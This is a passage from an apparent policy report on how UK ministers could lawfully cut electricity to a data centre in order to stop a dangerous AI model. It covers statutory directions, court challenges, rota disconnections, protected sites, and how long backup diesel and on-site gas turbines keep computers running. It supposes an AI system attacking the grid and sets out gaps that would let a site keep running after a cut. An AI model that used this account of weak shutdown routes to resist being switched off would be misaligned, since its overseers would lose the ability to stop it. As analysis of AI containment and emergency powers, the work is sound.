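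A section 96 direction may be harder to challenge than *Tameside* suggests. Lord Wilberforce stressed that the education secretary was overruling a council that had its own powers and a mandate from voters. He said that where an Act simply gives a minister a discretion, the court's power of review is "still real" but limited. Section 96 looks more like a simple discretion of that kind.

### Deference on national security

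Courts are even more cautious when a minister relies on national security. The main authority is *Secretary of State for the Home Department v. Rehman* (2001), in which the Home Secretary wanted to deport a Pakistani minister of religion because of alleged links to a militant group. A special tribunal had allowed his appeal, partly because it was not satisfied "to a high civil balance of probabilities" that the allegations were true. The House of Lords disagreed, holding that the Home Secretary was assessing a future danger and did not have to prove each allegation separately to that standard.

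Lord Hoffmann said that the meaning of "national security" was a question of law for the tribunal, but that whether something was in the interests of national security was a matter of judgment for the government. The tribunal could still reject the government's view if the facts did not support it or if no reasonable minister could have held it.

A similar division would probably apply to section 96. The court would decide what "civil emergency" and "effects" mean, but would defer considerably to the minister's prediction of what an AI system might do to the grid. Some of Lord Hoffmann's reasons would apply well here, such as ministers' access to secret information and their responsibility to voters. Lord Slynn added that the state need not always wait for a direct threat before taking precautions, which fits the words "may be likely".

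But *Rehman* concerned a law that made national security a ground for deportation. National security is not a ground for a section 96 direction, so a minister could not justify a direction about a training run by telling the court that it was a matter of national security. The court might defer to the minister on a doubtful forecast of disruption, but the direction would still need a link to electricity.

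### Singling out one company

The closest parallel to cutting off a data centre through its network operator is *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013). According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary, the Treasury directed everyone in the British financial sector to stop doing business with Bank Mellat, a large Iranian bank, because of its alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme. As with a section 96 direction to a network operator, the government targeted the bank by giving orders to other companies.

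The bank won narrowly. The UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* gives the majorities as six to three on procedure and five to four on substance. The procedure was unfair because the Treasury had given the bank no notice or chance to respond before making the order. Section 96 requires the minister to consult only the company receiving the direction, but after *Bank Mellat* a court might well hold that fairness also requires the minister to consult the data centre. The minister could answer that there was no time, or that a warning would have let the operator move the model elsewhere. That answer would be stronger on the first night of an attack than after two weeks of government meetings.

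On the substance, the majority objected to singling out one bank. The passage quoted in Administrative Law Matters' *First Principles* calls the distinction between Bank Mellat and other Iranian banks "arbitrary and irrational", because the risk was inherent in banking and comparable banks could still use the London markets. A minister who cut off one data centre while three others ran the same model would face a similar complaint. The minister could answer it with evidence that the attack was coming from that site, but not with a general belief that large AI models are dangerous.

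### Property rights

The Human Rights Act 1998 generally requires ministers to respect the rights in the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 1 of the Convention's First Protocol protects the possessions of companies as well as people. Bank Mellat relied on it in a separate claim over Treasury orders made in 2011 and 2012, arguing that the orders unjustifiably interfered with its property, according to vLex's *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury*.

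A data centre operator would have to show that a power cut interfered with its possessions. It would still own the building and the computers but could not use them, and courts accept that controlling the use of property can be an interference. An AI company renting a hall might rely on its lease or its own equipment as the possessions affected.

The right still allows the government to control property in the public interest if it has a legal basis and strikes a fair balance. Protecting the electricity supply is clearly a good enough aim, so the main question would probably be whether the minister could have achieved it with less damage. If the operator was willing to stop the model itself, cutting off the whole building and all its other tenants would be hard to defend. The length of the cut and the absence of compensation under section 96 would also matter. A court would probably uphold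 a six-hour cut during an attack, but it might not uphold a six-month cut with no review and no payment.

### How quickly a court could suspend a direction

In a real emergency, the speed of the courts could matter more than the strength of the arguments. A judge can suspend a government decision within hours, at night if necessary, until a full hearing. The judge would normally weigh the harm of leaving the direction in force against the harm of suspending it. Few judges would order the power back on if there were credible evidence of an attack on the grid. They would be more willing to if the minister could not explain what the data centre had to do with electricity.

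A final ruling would take longer. The *Tameside* dispute moved unusually fast because the school year was about to begin. The education secretary gave his direction on 11 June 1976 and went to court a week later. Hansard (1976), the official record of Parliament, dates the first hearing to 5 July and the order in his favour to 12 July. The Court of Appeal reversed that order on 26 July, and on 2 August, just over seven weeks after the direction, the House of Lords announced that the education secretary had lost. By contrast, the Treasury made its order against Bank Mellat on 9 October 2009, and the bank did not win until 19 June 2013, according to the UKSC Blog's *Case Comment*.

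Delay would usually favour the minister. In Tameside, the council had to carry out the direction itself, and the minister needed a court order to make it act. A network operator given a direction would probably disconnect the data centre straight away, and the company running the data centre would have to seek a court order while its computers were off. If the minister had told the network operator to keep the direction secret, the company's lawyers might spend the first few hours trying to find out whether a direction had been given.

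## Other statutory powers over electricity supply and use

Section 96 has two weaknesses as a way to stop a data centre: the minister usually has to direct some other company, and ignoring the direction is not an offence. The *Energy Act 1976* has neither weakness, because it lets a minister tell businesses how they may use electricity and makes disobedience a crime. But its widest powers can be used only after a formal declaration, which normally lapses within weeks unless Parliament approves it. Ministers can also give orders to power stations and, as a last resort, make new emergency law.

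### Directions to power stations

Section 34 of the Electricity Act 1989 is mainly about fuel. The minister can order the operator of a power station to build up and maintain a certain stock of fuel, such as enough to run the station for thirty days. The minister can also tell the operator when to use the stock, and can require it to run the station, or not to run it, for specified periods, at specified levels of output or on specified fuels.

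The UK Parliament originally set the threshold at a capacity of 50 MW, and the section still gives that figure. According to a note to the official online text, a 1990 order lowered the threshold to 10 MW, which brings in many small stations. The minister could change it again by order, to at most 100 MW. The section does not cover stations that run on waste or manufactured gases.

The minister does not have to identify an emergency before using section 34. Hansard (2002) records a minister telling MPs that the government would generally use these powers to prepare for an actual or possible emergency in generation, distribution or supply, but the section does not require this policy.

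Section 35 lets the minister direct transmission companies and NESO to carry on their licensed activities in a specified way, or with a view to specified objectives. The minister can use this power only while a section 34 direction about running a station or using its stocks is in force. The UK Parliament must receive copies of directions under both sections, with the same exceptions for national security and commercial interests as in section 96. Disobeying a direction without a reasonable excuse is an offence, and the fine can be unlimited. In England and Wales, only the minister can prosecute.

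The UK Government's *Fuel Security Code* (2019) sets out the detailed arrangements. Standing directions on fuel stocks have been in force since 31 March 1990, so this power, unlike section 96, is known to have been used. Licences incorporate the Code, so Ofgem can enforce it like any other licence condition. The Code does not bind exempt generators, but they must still obey a direction.

When the minister orders a station to run or stop, a "security period" begins, either immediately or on a later date set by the direction. If the minister also gives the system operator a direction, the operator pursues the minister's objectives by giving instructions under the Grid Code (the technical rules for the transmission system) or by paying companies to change how much electricity they produce or use. Distribution companies must run their networks consistently with these actions, which override the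 industry's codes where the two conflict. Generators have 60 days after the security period to submit claims for exceptional costs to an industry panel, and electricity suppliers pay whatever the panel allows.

### Why control of generators is a poor way to reach one customer

The minister could not reliably stop a data centre by ordering a nearby power station to shut down, because both share a network with every other station and customer in Great Britain. If a 500 MW gas-fired power station were shut down to stop a 50 MW data centre, NESO would call on other generators or import more power, and the data centre would probably keep running. If NESO could not replace the lost output, the network companies would have to cut off customers over a wide area, and the data centre might not be among them. A contract to buy power from a particular wind farm would make no difference, because it determines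 who pays whom, not where the electricity flows.

Section 35 comes closer, because it covers the companies that can switch off a site on the transmission system. It does not define the "objectives" that the minister may specify, so in a severe fuel shortage a minister might argue that disconnecting a few very large customers was a reasonable one. But a minister who gave a power station a token instruction just to use section 35 against a data centre would be using the power for the wrong purpose under *Padfield*. Section 35 also does not cover distribution companies, which supply almost all existing sites.

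Section 34 could matter much more to a data centre with its own generators. It applies to anyone who operates a station above the threshold, with or without a licence, even if the station supplies no one else. A campus with 40 MW of gas turbines powering only its own servers would probably qualify. The minister could then order the data centre company itself not to run the turbines.

Backup diesel generators are a less certain case. An average 12 MW site needs more than 10 MW of backup capacity to run at full load, so it would pass the threshold if a court accepted that a row of emergency generators was a "generating station". The minister might then be able to have the grid supply cut under section 96 and use section 34 to stop the site from switching to its own power. An order to save diesel for hospitals during a shortage would fit section 34 well, but an order meant only to keep an AI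 model offline would be much harder to defend.

### Conservation orders under the Energy Act 1976

The *Energy Act 1976* covers oil, gas, other fuels and electricity throughout the United Kingdom. Under section 1, the minister can make orders regulating or prohibiting their production, supply, acquisition or use. Because the power covers use, it applies to ordinary data centres, which are outside section 96 of the Electricity Act because they only use electricity.

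The minister can make an order about electricity use even when no emergency has been declared, if it seems desirable "for the purpose of conserving energy". The minister must first consult organisations that represent the consumers and suppliers the order would affect. Either House of Parliament can annul the order afterwards. An order can apply to particular people or premises as well as to whole classes, so in principle it could limit one named data centre's electricity use.

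Because this power can be used only to conserve energy, it is a poor tool for stopping dangerous AI. Shutting down a large training run would save a lot of electricity, but if the minister's real concern was the model, a court would probably find that the order was not made to conserve energy. The case for an order would be stronger in a cold January with low gas stocks, when the government wanted big users to cut back. Even then, a minister who restricted AI training but not other computing would need an energy-related reason, such as evidence that training could more easily wait until spring.

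Enforcement is also weak. Breaking a conservation order is an offence, but the penalty is a fine. Officials can demand documents but have no right to enter premises just to check compliance. The minister can also direct any business to keep records about electricity and to provide estimates, forecasts and returns. This could help officials find out, well before an emergency, how much of a site's power goes to AI, but a company might object that information about which model it was training did not relate to electricity.

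### What an Order in Council adds

The full powers of the *Energy Act 1976* become available when the King makes an Order in Council under section 3. One ground is that an actual or threatened emergency affecting fuel or electricity supplies exists or is imminent, and makes it necessary for the government to have temporary "exceptional powers for controlling the sources and availability of energy". The other ground is an international obligation to deal with a fuel shortage.

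An AI system attacking the grid could well meet the first test. A training run that might help someone make a biological weapon would fail it, for the same reason it fails the section 96 test. The 1976 test is probably a little harder to meet in borderline cases, since "imminent" and "necessary" are stronger than "may be likely" and "expedient".

Parliament has more control than under section 96, but only after an Order has taken effect. An Order made because of an emergency takes effect at once and lapses after 28 days unless both Houses approve it. The 28 days exclude any period when the House of Commons is adjourned for more than four days. Once approved, the Order can last for up to a year, and both Houses can extend it a year at a time. An Order made to meet an international obligation does not need their approval and has no time limit.

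While an Order is in force, the minister can make section 1 orders without showing that they would conserve energy and without the usual duty to consult. Section 2 also lets the minister give directions to any business about its use of electricity. A direction can prohibit use "for specified purposes or during specified periods", so it could allow a data centre to keep running hospital software while banning it from training AI models. A power cut could stop the training alone only if the training had its own building or circuit.

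Section 2 can also apply to a tenant. An AI company that rents a data hall in Slough is carrying on a business that uses electricity, and the minister could direct it by name without involving the landlord. This would be possible even if the company had its headquarters in California, because the Act covers activity that takes place only partly in the United Kingdom. The Act does not require the minister to lay a copy of such a direction before Parliament.

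The penalties for disobeying a direction are much heavier than for a conservation order, with up to two years in prison, an unlimited fine or both. Directors and managers are personally guilty if they consented to the offence or caused it by neglect. Officials can visit premises to check compliance and, in urgent cases, ask a magistrate for a warrant to enter by force.

A direction to a data centre does not itself cut off the electricity. If the company refused to obey, or had lost control of its own system and was afraid to admit it, the computers would keep running until somebody cut the power. The minister might therefore also want to direct the electricity companies. Section 2 lets the minister stop a supplier from supplying specified persons. It does not mention companies that only carry electricity, but the UK Government takes the view in ESEC that the minister could use either Act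 to order network operators to carry out planned power cuts.

### Percentage cuts and relief from contracts

ESEC describes one order that ministers might make under the 1976 Act, which would require industrial, commercial and other premises to reduce their electricity consumption by a certain percentage. The UK Government expects such orders to exempt some premises and purposes, and this list would probably be longer than the list of sites that keep their supply during planned power cuts. The minister might also direct suppliers to identify the sites that use the most electricity, so that officials could monitor compliance.

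Under a 20% order, a data centre drawing 50 MW would have to come down to 40 MW. The operator would decide how, so an AI company could drop less important work and keep its biggest training run going. The order could therefore relieve the grid, but it would be a very unreliable way to stop a particular model. The baseline would matter a great deal for new sites, because their demand grows for years after they connect. If the 20% cut were measured from last winter's consumption, a site that had since doubled its demand could lose more than half its electricity.

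Unlike section 96, the *Energy Act 1976* also deals with contracts. While an Order in Council is in force, the minister can authorise people who supply or use electricity to disregard their legal and contractual obligations. A network operator with this authority could disconnect a customer without being liable for breach of contract, as long as it kept to the terms of the authority.

A data centre might want the same protection against its own tenants and customers. An authority can cover any obligation "relating to or involving the supply or use" of electricity, which would clearly include a landlord's promise to keep power flowing to a rented hall. It is less clear whether it would cover a promise to finish a computing job by a set date, since the contract might not mention electricity. The minister also has to grant the authority, and ESEC states only that this may happen "where appropriate".

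### The three-day week and the fuel protests

The best-known precedent for limiting business use of electricity predates the 1976 Act. In late 1973, an overtime ban by coal miners and an international oil crisis left power stations short of fuel. Parliament passed the *Fuel and Electricity (Control) Act 1973* on 6 December as a temporary measure. It covered the production, supply, acquisition and use of electricity, and included an early version of the power to excuse breaches of contract.

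From 1 January to 7 March 1974, most businesses could use electricity on only three consecutive days each week, and could not work longer hours on those days. Essential services such as hospitals were exempt. Many factories and offices closed for the rest of the week, and many workers lost pay. Power to business premises generally stayed on, so the government relied mainly on businesses to obey. That approach suited a long shortage, in which a few businesses breaking the rules would do little harm, but it would be much riskier if one data centre were the whole problem.

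In September 2000, farmers and lorry drivers protesting about fuel tax blockaded refineries and fuel depots. Thousands of petrol stations ran dry within days. Ministers obtained an Order in Council under the 1976 Act so they could reserve fuel for essential services, and the main blockades ended after about a week. The House of Commons was in summer recess, so the 28-day limit would not have started until MPs returned. An Order made early in a long recess could therefore stay in force for months without a vote.

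The 2000 protests were about petrol and diesel, but an Order in Council can extend beyond the fuel that is short. Section 3 makes the powers in sections 1 and 2 available "to their fullest extent", and those powers cover electricity. An Order made because of a petrol shortage would therefore give the minister a legal route to direct data centres, although a court would still expect the direction to serve an energy purpose. Rationing came up again in September 2026, when LADbible's *Government confirms who gets first priority on fuel* (2026) reported on proposals to ration fuel and impose a 50 mph speed limit.

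### Making new law in an emergency

The *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* lets the government make new law, not just give orders under existing law. Emergency regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could do, including closing a data centre or confiscating its computers, with or without compensation. An event in Britain or abroad can count as an emergency if it threatens serious damage to human welfare, for example through loss of life, even if it does not involve electricity. A training run that could soon lead to a deadly pandemic might therefore qualify. The King makes the regulations by Order in Council, or a senior minister can make them if waiting for an Order would cause serious delay. The need must be urgent, the measures must be proportionate, and the government would have to explain why powers such as section 96 were too slow or too weak. Regulations lapse seven days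 after ministers lay them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though the government can make new ones. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026) calls the powers a "last resort", and ministers did not use them even during the coronavirus pandemic.

### How the powers compare

| Power | Who must obey | What triggers it | What Parliament does | Does it reach a data centre directly? |
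|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 96, Electricity Act 1989 | Licence holders, and exempt generators and suppliers | A civil emergency that may disrupt electricity supplies, or a need to protect the industry's sites | Receives a copy unless the minister withholds it, but does not vote | Only if the operator also generates or sells electricity |
| Sections 34 and 35, Electricity Act 1989 | Operators of power stations of 10 MW or more; also transmission companies and NESO while certain section 34 directions are in force | No emergency needed | Receives a copy unless the minister withholds it, but does not vote | Only through the site's own generators |
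| *Energy Act 1976*, without an Order in Council | Anyone to whom the conservation order applies | A wish to conserve energy | Either House can annul the order | Yes |
| *Energy Act 1976*, with an Order in Council | Any business that produces, supplies or uses electricity | An emergency affecting fuel or electricity supplies, or an international obligation | Both Houses must approve an emergency Order within 28 days, not counting long breaks | Yes, including tenants |
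| *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* | Anyone to whom the regulations apply | An urgent and serious threat to welfare, the environment or security that existing law cannot deal with adequately | Both Houses must approve the regulations within seven days of receiving them | Yes, if the regulations provide for it |

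## How a cut would be carried out and how long backup power lasts

Whether a minister used section 96 or the Energy Act 1976, the network companies would carry out the cut. The main published plan for cutting supply is ESEC, which the UK Government revised in April 2026. It spreads a shortage over as many customers as possible and has no procedure for cutting off one data centre, although that would involve the same companies and much of the same equipment. Most data centres have backup power that could keep their computers running for hours or days after the grid supply stopped, and a site with its own gas turbines might be able to keep running indefinitely.

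### From the minister to the substation

Suppose several power stations fail during a cold week in January and NESO expects to be short of electricity for days. The Industry Emergency Response Team would assess whether other measures could cover the gap and check that the network operators were ready to make planned cuts. If the cuts had to last a long time, officials would ask the minister to consider using emergency powers.

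The minister would consult the companies and then give them a section 96 direction, which NESO would turn into detailed instructions for rota disconnections. Each network operator must keep its procedures up to date and be able to start within 24 hours of the minister's decision.

Once the cuts begin, NESO and the department follow a daily timetable. By 14.00, NESO recommends a rota for the 24 hours starting at 00.30 that night. Officials confirm it by 15.00. NESO then looks for ways to reduce the cuts, and by 17.30, seven hours before the rota starts, it sends the network operators a schedule with exact switching times. The public can see the rota online. NESO can change it at any time if the shortage eases or worsens.

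The network operators cut customers off in groups called load blocks. Each distribution network has 18 blocks with about 5% of its demand in each, so the blocks cover about 90% of demand. The rest goes to Protected Sites, which keep their supply. According to Ofgem (2026), every other customer has a block letter, which appears on electricity bills. A data centre in block K would lose power at the same time as the homes and shops in that block.

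Each cut nominally lasts three hours, so a day has eight periods. The operators stagger the switching to avoid sudden swings in demand. If nine blocks had to come back on while nine others went off, the changeover could take up to an hour.

### How much supply a site would lose

With one block off at a time, the rota takes 18 periods, or 54 hours, to reach every block, so a site is without grid power for an average of 3 hours in every 54. With nine blocks off at a time, a site is without it half the time.

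| Blocks off at a time | Share of demand cut | Average time a site is off | Hours off per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 5% | 3 hours in 54 | 9 |
| 4 | About 20% | 12 hours in 54 | 37 |
| 9 | About 45% | 27 hours in 54 | 84 |
| 18 | About 90% | All the time | 168 |

The table assumes cuts around the clock. The UK Government thinks a shortage is more likely to affect only the morning and evening peaks. In that case, blocks lose power in alphabetical order, and the next shortage starts with the block after the last one cut. If one block were cut for one period each evening, a given data centre would lose power for three hours every 18 days.

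For cuts that continue day and night, a second plan concentrates each block's cuts on three days of the week. In the published table for the lowest level of cuts, block A is off from 00.30 to 03.30 on Monday, from 15.30 to 18.30 on Wednesday, and from 00.30 to 03.30 on Sunday. A data centre in that block would have power for the other 159 hours of the week.

Under ESEC, network operators have to treat all customers except Protected Sites equally, as far as is reasonably practicable. This rule also covers large sites that take their power directly from the transmission system. However, an operator may spare an area where small generators are sending a significant amount of power to the grid, and a data centre there would keep its supply too.

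Equal treatment will get harder as data centres grow. Peak demand in Great Britain last winter was 45 GW, according to *Pipe dream*, an energy newsletter article by Anthony at GridteamAI (2026). At that level, one block across the whole country comes to a little over 2 GW. The five data centres planned at Elstree could together draw almost half as much. A minister might well be tempted to switch off a few such sites and leave the homes in a block alone. ESEC leaves some room for this, since equal sharing may be impossible in a severe shortage, and officials would then advise the minister according to the circumstances. But the minister would choose sites by how much power they used, regardless of what their computers were doing.

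### Cuts that need no minister

Since 13 August 2026, NESO has been able to start rotating power cuts without a direction. Ofgem approved the Demand Control Rotation Protocol, a new part of the Grid Code, for brief shortages that NESO can forecast at least eight hours ahead. NESO could already cut demand at little or no notice, but those cuts relied on fixed groups, so the same customers lost power each time.

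The protocol uses ESEC's 18 blocks. Four stay out of the rotation so that NESO can still cut up to 20% of demand in a sudden emergency. Network operators disconnect the other 14 in turn, for three hours at a time. They must make eight blocks available within eight hours of NESO's notice and all 14 within 24 hours, or as soon as reasonably practicable after that. If one block is off at a time, a site in the rotation would lose power for an average of 3 hours in every 42.

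The protocol does not apply to customers that connect directly to the transmission system, although ESEC does, according to NESO's *Final Modification Report GC0176* (2026). The largest new data centres could therefore keep running while average-sized ones took turns being cut off with other customers. The industry group that worked on the protocol did not rule out adding direct customers later. It also thought the arrangements for independent distribution operators connected to regional networks, which serve some data centres, needed a review.

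In a long shortage, NESO could start cuts under the protocol while the minister was still consulting companies about a direction, then move to ESEC without regrouping customers, because both use the same blocks. The protocol would not help a minister deal with a dangerous AI model, because it covers only shortages and NESO cannot use it to target an individual customer.

Ofgem has also been exploring mandatory curtailment specifically for data centres, which would have to reduce their demand when the system was under stress. Ofgem planned to consult on this in autumn 2026 and might put it in the Grid Code or in connection agreements. It argues that this backstop would let the grid take on more data centres sooner, because planners could make less cautious assumptions. Operators have warned that compulsory cuts would make sites harder to finance and would be much harder on some businesses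 than others. If the measure goes ahead, NESO may not need a ministerial direction to make data centres use less power in a shortage. The measure is meant to protect the grid, but sites would have to be able to reduce their demand on instruction, which could also be useful in an AI emergency.

### Cutting off one data centre

The rota would be a very poor way to stop one data centre, because the site's power would come back after three hours. Keeping it off for longer would mean keeping power off for the whole block, which accounts for about a twentieth of the region's demand. The minister would instead need to give a particular direction that kept the site's supply off until further notice.

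The switching could be much quicker than under ESEC. Network operators need time to rearrange their networks before they can rotate cuts across a whole region, but they routinely disconnect individual circuits for repairs and maintenance. It would take longer to hold the consultation and work out which other customers would lose power.

If a data centre has its own line, the network operator could cut off the data centre while keeping the surrounding area supplied. ESEC calls such a line a discrete feeder, meaning a high-voltage circuit that connects only one site to the operator's system. In ESEC, the purpose of a discrete feeder is to let the operator keep a site such as a hospital supplied while the surrounding area is off.

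If a data centre has no dedicated line, cutting its power would also cut off its neighbours. ESEC covers the opposite case, where customers next to a Protected Site keep their supply because nobody can disconnect them separately. It calls the electricity these customers use "associated load". Network operators already estimate this load when they decide which sites to protect, and a minister could use a similar estimate to see how a cut at a data centre would affect others. If a care home was on the same circuit, the minister might have to arrange a generator for it first, or decide against the cut.

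Large data centres are more likely to have dedicated lines, because an ordinary local circuit could not carry their demand. But they often have several, as Microsoft's planned site in north Acton does, so the direction would have to cover them all.

If a site suddenly stopped drawing several hundred megawatts, generation would have to fall by the same amount to keep the grid balanced. NESO would therefore need to know about the cut in advance, even if the direction went only to a network operator. Where time allowed, reducing the site's demand in steps would be safer, but this would require the data centre's cooperation, which the minister might not have or might not want to ask for.

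### Protected Sites

Some data centres could avoid the rota. ESEC has four tiers of site that may qualify for protection. Tier 0 covers energy infrastructure such as power stations and gas terminals, and Tier 1 covers major hospitals. Tier 2 includes ambulance control centres, prisons, water treatment works and data centres "vital to the operation of Essential Services". Tier 3 is for industries such as steel and glass, where repeated cuts could seriously damage the plant or stop it for more than 12 hours at a time.

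A Tier 2 data centre needs a letter of support from the responsible government department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It must also show that it cannot install standby generation, or that standby generation alone would not keep the essential service going. This normally rules data centres out, because most have generators. The site must also have its own line, or one that would keep very few other customers supplied, although the energy department can make an exception to the line requirement.

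An AI company would probably struggle to get that far. ESEC does not define "Essential Services", but a training run for a new model is hard to describe as one. A data centre that runs hospital record systems has a much better case. The case for AI services could improve if hospitals or the emergency services came to depend on them.

The government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, according to Clark and colleagues. The designation does not put them on the protected list, and ITPro's *Government holds talks with data centre operators over energy blackout threat* reports that it brings no formal protections.

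Unless it has agreed an exemption, a Protected Site must also reduce its consumption during the cuts to what the protected function needs, as far as is reasonably practicable, and keep records that the energy department can ask to see. If a building ran both hospital systems and AI training, the operator would have to stop the training. The records would show whether consumption had fallen, but probably not which computers were still on.

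The protected list applies only during an electricity shortage, so it would not prevent a minister from giving a section 96 direction to cut off a listed site for another reason, such as a cyberattack coming from the building. The listing would still be a strong reason for caution, because the government would already have accepted that losing power there could harm public health, essential services or national security.

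### Batteries and generators

Some computers can tolerate a power gap of only 6 milliseconds, according to techUK's *Briefing Note* (2017), a guide to emergency generation by the technology industry's trade association. Diesel generators usually need 7 to 30 seconds to start and take on the load, so batteries or a heavy spinning flywheel take over immediately. Many sites wait four or five seconds before starting the generators, because most grid disturbances last less than three seconds.

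Data centres with only batteries for backup make up a very small part of the British market, measured by energy use. The batteries last long enough for the operator to shut the computers down safely or hand the work to another site. A power cut would stop such a data centre within minutes, or perhaps an hour or two if it had unusually large batteries. The north Acton site, planned without backup diesel generators, may also be vulnerable. Its separate grid supplies are good protection against a broken transformer, but would not help if a minister ordered National Grid to switch them all off.

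At most other sites, a cut would have no immediate effect on the computers. Operators usually buy enough generators to supply the site's maximum demand, plus at least one spare, so they would not have to choose which computers to keep on. In techUK's example, a site that needs 3 megavolt-amperes (roughly 3 MW) has four generators of 1 megavolt-ampere each, and any three can carry the full load.

Few sites have much experience of running on generators for long. techUK estimated in 2017 that a typical British data centre needed its generators about once every 18 months, for short power failures, and that most sites would never face a major grid outage. Operators usually test generators for up to an hour a month. These tests show that the generators will start, but they are weaker evidence of how the generators would perform on the third day of continuous use. Some sites would probably lose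 part of their power well before the fuel ran out.

### How long the diesel lasts

There appears to be no official figure for how long British data centres can run on their stored diesel. Operators commonly advertise one to three days at full load. The Environment Agency's *Application Bespoke Decision Document* (2023), on a permit for one data centre, describes storing enough diesel on site as essential to the centre's resilience. The Agency, which regulates pollution in England, also agreed that the operator could use hydrotreated vegetable oil, a renewable substitute for diesel.

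The fuel can last much longer than the advertised time, because few sites run at full load. At the 44% average load implied by NESO's forecast for 2030, a tank that held two days' fuel at full load would last about four and a half days, or slightly less because engines are less efficient at partial load. The computers might therefore still be running two days after a minister expected them to stop.

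After that, the site would depend on deliveries. Large diesel generators use very roughly 250 litres for each megawatt-hour of electricity. An average 12 MW data centre drawing half its capacity would therefore burn about 36,000 litres a day, which is around one large road tanker. A company with a good fuel contract could manage that. A site drawing 100 MW would need about 16 tankers a day, and even a small delay could leave it short of fuel. Diesel is therefore a much less reliable backup for the largest AI sites, at least once they have used the fuel stored on site.

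Diesel deliveries would be hardest to get during a national shortage, when hospitals, water companies and telephone networks might all want fuel at once. ITPro reported that officials and data centre companies held talks before the 2024 infrastructure designation about allocating fuel for backup generators if the grid had to cut power. If the minister cut off only one data centre, depots and roads would be working normally and its supplier could keep sending tankers. Section 96 would not let the minister stop these deliveries, since fuel merchants are not electricity companies, but the Energy Act 1976 might.

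Environmental permits could also limit how long the generators run. *Data Centre FAQ*, a draft guide to the permits (Tee, 2018), refers to a limit of 500 hours for operational or emergency use. If that is an annual limit, as is usual for generators of this kind, it would allow just under 21 days of continuous running a year. In a rota with one block off at a time, a site would stay within the limit, because it would need its generators for only about 487 hours a year. With nine blocks off at a time, it would reach the limit in six weeks. Regulators might relax the rules in a real emergency, and data centre companies have already asked the Environment Agency to relax one rule so that they could start their diesel generators.

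A site with full diesel tanks could therefore keep running for days after a power cut. A cut could still be enough if the minister wanted to end a training run that had two months left. It would be far too slow against an AI system that was attacking the grid, because the system could continue its attack until the diesel ran out, as long as the building still had an internet connection.

### Gas turbines instead of the grid

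Some new data centres may have no grid supply to cut, because developers can use gas to generate electricity on site. A gas connection typically takes six to 24 months. The average wait for a grid connection in the UK is around nine years, according to the consultancy Ember, as reported by PoliticsHome. Cawley (2026) reports in *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay* that Nscale, an AI computing company backed by the chip maker Nvidia, faces years of delay at what it hoped would be the country's largest AI supercomputer because it cannot get enough power from the grid.

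New Power's *Gas networks claim data centre connection inquiries tripled in 2025* reports figures from Future Energy Networks, which represents the gas network companies. Data centre developers made 113 enquiries about gas connections in 2024 and 2025, with around three times as many in 2025 as in 2024. In April 2026, the networks were processing 46 applications, and seven had secured a connection. In June, Ofgem put active cases at around 117, including enquiries, and understood that data centres were the main reason for the increase. Some of these are speculative, and several enquiries can concern the same project.

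The seven secured connections total 15.4 TWh of gas, apparently per year. Anthony at GridteamAI calculates that this could produce roughly 6 to 8 TWh of electricity, assuming engines or turbines that are 40% to 50% efficient. That averages about 700 to 880 MW over a year, or more than 100 MW per connection. It is also roughly a third of the electricity that NESO expects all data centres to use in 2030. The real output could be much lower, because developers may not build every project and may want some of the gas only for backup.

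Government policy now supports this approach for some sites. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), published in October, is a voluntary agreement that offers data centres help if they meet tests on matters such as energy bills, the environment and national security. Clark and colleagues report that "exceptionally strategic" data centres will be able to use on-site generation, such as gas turbines, while they wait for a grid connection. *'Completely lacking in teeth'* (Alexander, 2026) quotes the aim as being to "bridge the gap to grid connections" and also reports campaigners' objections to the effect on the climate.

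Planning rules may affect the size of these plants. On-site generation above certain thresholds needs a separate consent under the system for nationally significant infrastructure (Standing and Thomas, 2026, *Data centres and on-site energy generation*). However, ministers are making it easier to deal with a data centre and its generators together. In Cardiff, a developer has proposed a temporary 49.9 MW gas plant for a data centre campus, just below the size that would need Welsh government approval (DCD, *Curtis Hall proposes temporary 49.9MW gas power plant*).

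An order to a network operator would not cut power to a site that gets all its electricity from its own turbines. Pure Data Centre Group switched on such a site near Dublin in March 2026, using gas turbines and batteries that operate independently of the grid, according to Digitalisation World's *Data centres and the challenge of access to affordable and sustainable power*. British law does not apply to the Dublin site, but at a similar site in Great Britain, the minister would have to interrupt the gas supply or use a power such as section 34 to order the turbines' operator not to run them.

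Gas turbines could also make a cut less effective long after a site was connected to the grid. A developer that had already bought them might keep them as backup, and because gas arrives by pipe, the site would not run out of fuel after a few days or need tanker deliveries. The site would still be vulnerable to a national gas shortage, which is one of the likelier reasons for electricity rationing. In an emergency that involved only one AI company, the gas would probably keep flowing.

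## How much AI computing runs on the British grid now

AI computing in Great Britain probably draws roughly 100 MW on average, though the true figure could easily be half or double that. The estimate is rough because nobody publishes a count of the AI chips there, and electricity meters do not separate AI from other computing. It is based on official statistics for data centres' electricity use and on details that the owners of a few AI machines have published. On any plausible assumption, Great Britain has a very small part of the world's AI computing, and a power cut there can stop only that part.

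### The size of the whole sector

The government's latest count is more than 220 data centres with around 2 GW of capacity, according to Anthony at GridteamAI (2026) in *Britain's data centre boom is a queue*. The count comes from the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Draft National Policy Statement for Data Centres* (2026). Anthony also found 2.0 GW connected in 2025 in NESO's data. The government figure appears to cover the whole United Kingdom and the NESO figure only Great Britain, but Northern Ireland has too few data centres for this to make much difference.

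Other counts differ more on the number of sites than on their capacity. The law firm CMS's *Powering the Future* reports about 450 data centres with 1.6 GW in 2024. That is twice as many sites as in the newer count but less capacity, so it probably includes many small server rooms that the newer count leaves out. Alexander (2026), in *Inside the reality of Britain's data centre boom*, used trade directories, company websites and government data to find 154 operating sites with just over 2.1 GW. This total is almost the same as the government's, but it covers only the computers' demand. With cooling and lighting included, these sites would need noticeably more than 2.1 GW at full load.

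Most of the sites are small. In Alexander's data, 93 of the 154 are under 10 MW, and they average about 3.5 MW each. The other 61 average about 29 MW. Only one site, a campus near Cardiff that belongs to the developer Vantage, exceeds 100 MW. It accounts for roughly 150 MW, or about 7% of the total.

### The electricity they actually use

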